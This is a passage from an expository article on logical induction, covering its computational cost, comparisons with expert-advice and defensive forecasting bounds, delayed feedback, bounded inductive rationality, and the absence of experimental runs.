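Those lists also affect the prices. On day 2 the market maker accepts any price at which the firm can gain at most 25 cents. In the two-trader example, a market maker that tries 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would stop at 50 cents, where the firm could gain at most 3.75 cents. One that tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would stop at 20 cents, where the firm could gain 24 cents. The order of the traders matters too. Moving a trader that risks less than a dollar from place 20 to place 1 lowers the cap on its gains from $6.3 million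 to $12. Both versions of the algorithm are logical inductors, but the one with that trader in place 1 would probably take much less time to correct the errors the trader exploits.

"Logical Induction" predicts a trade-off between the time it takes to calculate day n's prices and the number of days prices take to approach their limits, but leaves measuring it as an open problem. One simple way to converge in fewer steps is to read an existing inductor only on widely spaced days, but each reading then requires far more computation. No logical inductor has a computable bound on how long its prices take to converge, because such a bound would solve the halting problem.

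We can also reduce the computation needed each day by allowing fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say the framework would work just as well with traders limited to linear time. The method of combining traders would stay the same, but the resulting market would lose some of the properties they prove for polynomial-time traders. For instance, the market could fail to correct for a pattern that takes n³ steps to detect if no linear-time trader could profit from it.

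Using faster traders reduces the time spent running their programs, but the budgeter still has to check plausible worlds and the market maker still has to find prices. The time these two steps take depends mainly on how many sentences the firm trades, and even a linear-time trader can trade more and more sentences as the days pass. Limiting the number of sentences would save more time, but the market would cover only part of the language.

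Another variation restricts each order to a piecewise-linear function of the prices, made up of flat pieces. This simplifies the formulas but doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that finding a fixed point is PPAD-hard even for two-dimensional piecewise-linear functions, the case of a market with two sentences.

LIA also has no way to focus on a particular question. A person interested only in Goldbach's conjecture would have to compute prices for every sentence the firm trades, related or not. Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to steer the algorithm, though they suggest that a separate program could choose what to work on and use an inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related.

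They propose a practical version that covers a limited subject, uses a collection of constant-time and linear-time traders, and finds approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. Such a program would no longer have the proof that no efficient trader can exploit it. They describe its ability to learn logical patterns as an empirical question.

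## Finite-time bounds and attempts to run the algorithm

LIA combines the orders of many traders and gives more influence to those that make money. Simpler forecasting methods similarly combine the predictions of a fixed list of experts, and for many of these methods we can calculate the largest possible error after any number of rounds. Comparing them with LIA shows which features of the logical setting make a similar bound hard to obtain.

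### Prediction with expert advice

Suppose N experts each forecast a yes-or-no outcome in every round. A forecaster sees their forecasts, makes its own, and then learns the outcome. The loss in a round is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.2 if the outcome is yes and 0.8 if it is no. The forecaster's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert.

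The usual method starts every expert with a weight of 1 and forecasts the weighted average of their forecasts. After each round it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate. Write L for the forecaster's total loss and L* for the best expert's. At the end, the best expert alone has a weight of e^(−ηL*). The total weight starts at N, and an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that a round in which the forecaster loses ℓ multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). The total can't be less than the best expert's weight, so

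L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η is √(8 × ln N / T), and the regret is then at most

√(T × ln N / 2).

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses to make the forecaster look bad.

With 2^100 experts, ln N is about 69.3, and the regret after a million rounds is at most about 5,900, or 0.006 per round. Doubling the number of experts adds only 0.7 to ln N, so the bound barely changes, but the amount of computation doubles. A machine that could process 10^18 experts a second would need about 40,000 years to process all 2^100 in each round.

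### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a closer relative of LIA. The paper sets up a game between a forecaster and a gambler called Skeptic, who starts with one dollar. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of tickets it will buy at price p. The forecaster then chooses p, and the outcome y turns out to be 1 or 0. Skeptic's money changes by S(p) × (y − p).

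Vovk and his co-authors prove that the forecaster can always stop Skeptic from gaining. If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price and Skeptic doesn't trade. Otherwise, the forecaster chooses 1 if Skeptic would buy at every price and 0 if Skeptic would sell at every price.

This is the fixed-point step that LIA's market maker uses, applied to a market with one sentence. *Predictions as statements and decisions* presents Akimichi Takemura's 2004 generalization to forecasts over many possible outcomes. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Levin had essentially introduced the idea earlier, and others rediscovered it.

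Skeptic's money gives a finite-time bound on calibration. Cover the prices from 0 to 1 with 100 overlapping ranges, and give Skeptic two accounts for each range. One account bets on 1 and the other on 0, and each stakes a fraction ε of its money, tapering to nothing at the edges of its range. Skeptic splits its dollar equally, so each of the 200 accounts starts with half a cent. Skeptic's total never exceeds a dollar, so no account can grow by more than a factor of 200. From this and an inequality in the paper, the average error of the forecasts in a range is at most

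(ln 200)/(ε × n) + ε,

where n is the number of forecasts in the range, with those near its edges counting for less. If n is 10,000 and ε is 0.023, the average error is at most 4.6 percentage points. With a million forecasts in the range and ε set to 0.0023, it is at most 0.46 points.

The bound holds even when outcomes depend on the forecast. In a counterexample due to Dawid, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" behaves the same way. Defensive forecasts converge to 0.5 in this case, as an inductor's prices do, and for the same reason. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) also allows each expert's advice to be a continuous function of the forecast. The forecaster's total loss still exceeds the best expert's by at most a constant that depends on the number of experts.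 So traders who react to today's price, one of LIA's most unusual features, don't rule out a finite-time bound.

A forecaster can be well calibrated on average and still give uninformative forecasts. If Skeptic tests only the overall average, the forecaster can forecast 1 whenever past outcomes add up to more than its past forecasts, and 0 whenever they add up to less. Its errors never sum to more than 1 in either direction, even after a million coin tosses, but every forecast is a confident guess. The forecasts become informative only when Skeptic runs a richer set of tests. LIA's firm includes every efficient trader, which is the richest set the criterion allows.

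*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a survey by Perdomo and Recht (2025), derives many kinds of calibration from this approach. They describe its predictions as coming from "correcting past mistakes". This requires the forecaster to learn of its mistakes soon enough.

### A list that grows every day

The bound √(T × ln N / 2) needs a finite list of experts, but LIA adds a trader every day. The same proof works for an unending list if the experts start with unequal weights that add up to 1. It then gives a separate bound for each expert, with ln(1/w) in place of ln N, where w is that expert's starting weight. For the kth expert, with weight 2^(−k), ln(1/w) is k × ln 2.

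With a learning rate suited to expert k, the forecaster's average excess loss falls to 0.01 after about 3,470 × k rounds, which is 347,000 rounds for expert 100 and 3.5 million for expert 1,000. If expert k joins in round k, these rounds are counted from round k. No single time bound covers every expert, because new experts keep joining with even smaller weights.

LIA's caps on profit are also higher for traders later in the list, but they do not give a deadline in days. The expert has a deadline because each round reveals an answer.

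### When answers arrive late

If every answer arrives exactly 10,000 rounds late, we can run 10,000 copies of the forecaster and use each one once every 10,000 rounds. The answer to a copy's previous forecast has then arrived by the time it forecasts again. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* credits this kind of splitting to Weinberger and Ordentlich.

In a million rounds, each copy makes only 100 forecasts. With 2^100 experts, its regret could be as high as 59, or 0.59 per round. The delay makes the bound 100 times worse, the square root of 10,000. Forecasting 50% every time would lose only 0.5 per round, so the bound is useless. Bringing it back down to 0.006 per round takes ten billion rounds instead of a million.

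Delays can also vary without an upper limit. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows that a single learner can still adjust its learning rate, because it knows how late each answer was. It sets the rate using a quantity that includes a term for answers still missing.

In the logical setting, almost all of the answers may be missing. Suppose the answer to the question on day n arrives on day 2^n. By day one million, the forecaster has 19 answers and is waiting for 999,981. Even if those 19 had arrived without delay, the bound for 2^100 experts would be 1.35 per round, which is more than the largest possible loss of 1.

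*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* proves that sometimes no forecaster can make its average regret go to zero. The proof uses clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, as in the example about digits of π, but each cluster's outcome is decided by a fair coin flip that is revealed only afterwards. The loss is now the squared error, so a forecaster that always predicts 50% loses 0.25 each time, and no forecaster can do better on average.

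Suppose one expert, a "gambler", always forecasts heads with certainty, and the fourth coin lands heads. After 1,111 rounds, the 50% forecaster has lost 277.75. The fourth coin decides 1,000 of those rounds, so the gambler has lost at most 111, even if the three earlier coins all landed tails. The forecaster's regret is therefore at least 166.75, or 15% of the number of rounds. If the list also contains a gambler that always forecasts tails, the forecaster avoids high regret only by leaning toward the correct outcome on every new coin, which it will fail to do infinitely often.

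So two experts are enough to rule out any bound like √(T × ln N / 2), because regret no longer measures skill in this setting. Giving later rounds less weight can fix this problem for these clusters, but the same weights fail if the kth cluster has 10^(10^k) rounds.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two experts only on a sparse series of rounds, waiting for each round's answer before picking the next. If some expert on the list always makes the best possible forecasts, EvOp's forecasts converge to that expert's.

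EvOp has a bound on how long this takes, given a finite list of experts who keep disagreeing. The bound starts from a small number and repeatedly applies two functions, one for the delay before an answer and one for the wait until the experts next disagree. The number of repetitions depends on how small a chance of failure we want. If the experts disagree in every round and the answer to round n arrives in round 2^n, the repetitions give 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 and so on. The paper says that calling such bounds "weak" is "an understatement".

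### An illustration: 728 bets

The same numbers appear for a single trader that waits for proofs, though this example is only an illustration and not a bound on LIA or any other inductor. The trader starts with 2^(−100) dollars and buys theorems at about 91 cents each. It stakes all its money every time, and each settled bet increases that money by 10%. It needs 728 settled bets to reach one dollar, because 728 is the smallest whole number n for which 1.1^n exceeds 2^100.

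If a bet made on day n settles on day 2^n, the first few go as follows:

| Bet | Made on day | Settled on day | Money, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 1.61 |

The number of the last day in the table has 19,729 digits, and by then the trader has made only 61%. It reaches a dollar on a day given by a tower of 728 twos, each the exponent of the one below. If every bet settled in a day, the trader would reach a dollar in just under two years.

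Like the regret bound, the number of bets is modest because it grows with the logarithm of the trader's disadvantage. It equals ln(2^100) divided by ln 1.1, rounded up. Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for proofs. A real trader might not have to wait for them, because it could sell as soon as other traders pushed the price up, as the trader in the proof about unbiasedness from feedback does. But then the timing depends on when prices come to reflect the answer, and there is no general bound on that.

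### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) adapts logical induction to choices. In each round, an agent faces a new list of options, picks one and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses replace the traders, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Like the traders, the hypotheses have limited computing time.

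The theory makes two demands on the agent:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a fixed sum x_t or a ticket worth the 2^t-th binary digit of π in dollars. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly x_t. That promise is always kept, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, tickets pay 50 cents on average, which is more than the hypothesis promises,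 so the estimates must eventually be at least 49 cents too. The same goes for promises closer to 50 cents. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn the larger of x_t and 50 cents on average. It can do so only by taking the ticket when x_t is below 50 cents and the fixed sum when it is above, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids up to the reward it promises, but never more than it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

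The auction takes far less computation than LIA's search for prices. If each hypothesis needs on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a function that can grow as slowly as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such agent can keep to the order of g(t) steps.

We can calculate some finite-time figures from the construction. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance paid out, which is about 23.7 after a million rounds, or 0.00002 per round. But with such a small allowance, a better hypothesis can take a very long time to outbid a worse one. Suppose one hypothesis reliably earns 40 cents and bids 40 cents every round, while hypothesis 10 could earn 50. Hypothesis 10 can't outbid the first until it has collected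 40 cents, around round 10^17.

A larger allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the paper's conditions. Hypothesis 10 can then win the auction by about round 430, but the agent may overestimate by up to 0.0033 per round over the first million rounds. We can compute this trade-off between caution and speed in advance.

The agent has this advantage partly because it receives its reward before the next round. It learns what the ticket paid even if it never computed the 2^t-th digit of π. The theory therefore avoids the problem of late answers rather than solving it. The theory also doesn't assign probabilities to sentences. The paper leaves open whether a stronger version of the requirements could produce coherence like a logical inductor's.

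In return, the agent can handle situations where regret bounds fail. Suppose option A pays 50 cents, and option B pays a dollar if the agent's own program chooses A here and nothing if it doesn't. Whichever option the agent picks, the other would have paid 50 cents more, so an agent that doesn't randomise can't make its average regret go to zero. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless learns to take the 50 cents almost always. More generally, if a hypothesis can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent earns at least that much on average in the limit. Two such agents can learn to cooperate with each other, even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

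These guarantees also concern behavior in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that there cannot be a theory of how best to use ten hours of computing time, or of what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture.

### What anyone has run

No one appears to have published a test of a logical inductor at scale. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that the practical version they proposed "remains to be tested", and it still seems to be untested.

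The nearest thing is a small experiment by Vovk and colleagues with a defensive forecaster they call K29. In each round, K29 weights its past errors, giving the most weight to those from rounds when it made a similar forecast, and sets a price at which the weighted errors cancel. It finds this price by halving the range of possible prices ten times.

They ran K29 in MATLAB on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the fraction of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 0s followed by 1,000 1s. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the 0s began. When the 1s began, the forecasts rose again but paused around 50%.

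The first 1,000 rounds required about five million evaluations of a simple formula, which a modern computer can do easily. But K29 predicts one bit at a time and learns each answer immediately. It has no traders that look for logical relations between sentences, and it doesn't have to set many prices together. The experiment shows that a fixed-point forecaster can work quickly in one dimension, but it gives no evidence about how well LIA would predict theorems.

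*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical inductor theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. No finite-time version of the criterion seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

A short run of LIA on a few sentences could check that a program follows the construction correctly. It couldn't test whether the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, because any finite record of prices is compatible with that criterion. A useful experiment would measure how well the prices predict answers before they are revealed. For example, a market could price several thousand claims about the outputs of slow programs while those outputs are withheld. Experimenters could then compare the market's squared error with that of a simple forecaster that has the same computing time but uses only how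 often similar claims have been true.
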